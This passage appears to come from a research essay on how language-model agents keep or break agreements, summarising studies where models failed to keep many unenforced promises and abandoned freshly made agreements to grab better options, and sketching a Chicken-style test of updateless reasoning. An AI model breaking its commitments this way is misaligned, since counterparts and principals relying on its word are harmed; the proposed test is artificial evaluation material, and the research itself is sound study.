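As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients. It then chose to stop, because it would lose less money by giving up the payments than by cooking. An updateful agent would do the same. Claude had not met anything unforeseen, because it knew from the start how likely each price and loss was, and the rules did not allow the parties to renegotiate.

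The missing clauses are more relevant to awareness. The models included such clauses when the prompt encouraged them to, so they already had the ability. By Francetich and Schipper's test, a change of behaviour after "have you considered this?" is a sign of unawareness. But the models may have added the clauses because the prompt indicated that the user wanted them. The added clauses did little to make the contracts easier to carry out.

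*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a board game where players pay coloured chips to cross squares and can promise to pay for each other's moves. Six models, all from 2025, played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. When promises were not enforced, the models failed to keep 32 per cent of them on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures were due to a lack of chips, not bad faith.

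Contracts helped if a program enforced them. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract and 79 per cent with one written as code. With a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted move by move, both finished 46 per cent of the time. The two kinds of contract covered about as many squares, but players with the ordinary-language kind did less of the extra trading they still needed, often giving the contract as their reason. Wyse and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that precise contracts would do worse where the parties can't foresee every outcome.

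In the third experiment, from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models divided a pool of materials between their private projects. If their combined requests exceeded the pool, both got nothing. The models were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and they played 720 games of four rounds. They abandoned an agreement they had just made in 17.1 per cent of all rounds, and in 41.7 per cent of the rounds in which they asked for too much. A language model did this labelling, and it agreed only moderately with human readers. In one pairing, showing each model the other's projects lowered the rate only from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent.

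In games where the projects changed every round, models that accepted the other player's first proposal without changes ended up with a poor joint result more often than with the best one. The two results were about equally common when the projects were fixed.

Yao and colleagues describe two ways agreements failed. Sometimes a model proposed a split and then worked out its request from scratch, as though it had never made the proposal. At other times it noticed a more profitable option after the other side had accepted, and took that instead. The second pattern looks a little like awareness growth, but the study doesn't establish whether the option was new to the model. Nor does anything suggest that the model worked out what it would have agreed to if it had noticed the option earlier.

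### A test of open-mindedness

None of these experiments tests open-minded updatelessness. A test would need an agent that has chosen a policy, an opponent that responds to that policy, and a possibility that the agent conceives of only after choosing the policy. It would also need a way to distinguish a revised prior from an ordinary update.

Researchers could use an invented game with the payoffs of Chicken. Before playing, each model would read a log of 1,000 earlier opponents, full of irrelevant details such as the colour of a lamp on each. The log would include 50 blue lamps for half the models and 200 for the other half. Each model would then write down its policy and face an opponent that predicts its choices by running an exact copy of the model. At some point the model would read that opponents with blue lamps always dare, without learning the colour of this opponent's lamp. It could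 then work out from the log that its prior for such opponents should have been 0.05 or 0.2, depending on which log it read.

After a dare, an updateful model would swerve and a closed-minded one would keep going, whichever log they had read. Only an open-minded model would keep going if its log listed 50 blue lamps and swerve if it listed 200. The researchers could also have some models read about the lamps well before the game and others at the moment of the dare. If models with the same log chose differently depending on the timing, the dare would probably have influenced their reconstructed priors.

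The hardest part would be making sure the idea is new, since language models have read plenty about stubborn drivers. Separate copies of the models could first list every kind of opponent they can think of, and the researchers could disguise the game until opponents that always dare stopped appearing on the lists. The note about blue lamps is a compromise, because it gives the models a fact as well as an idea. In a purer version, the researchers would only ask whether such opponents might always dare, but then the log would no longer determine the right prior, and they would have to reconstruct it themselves.
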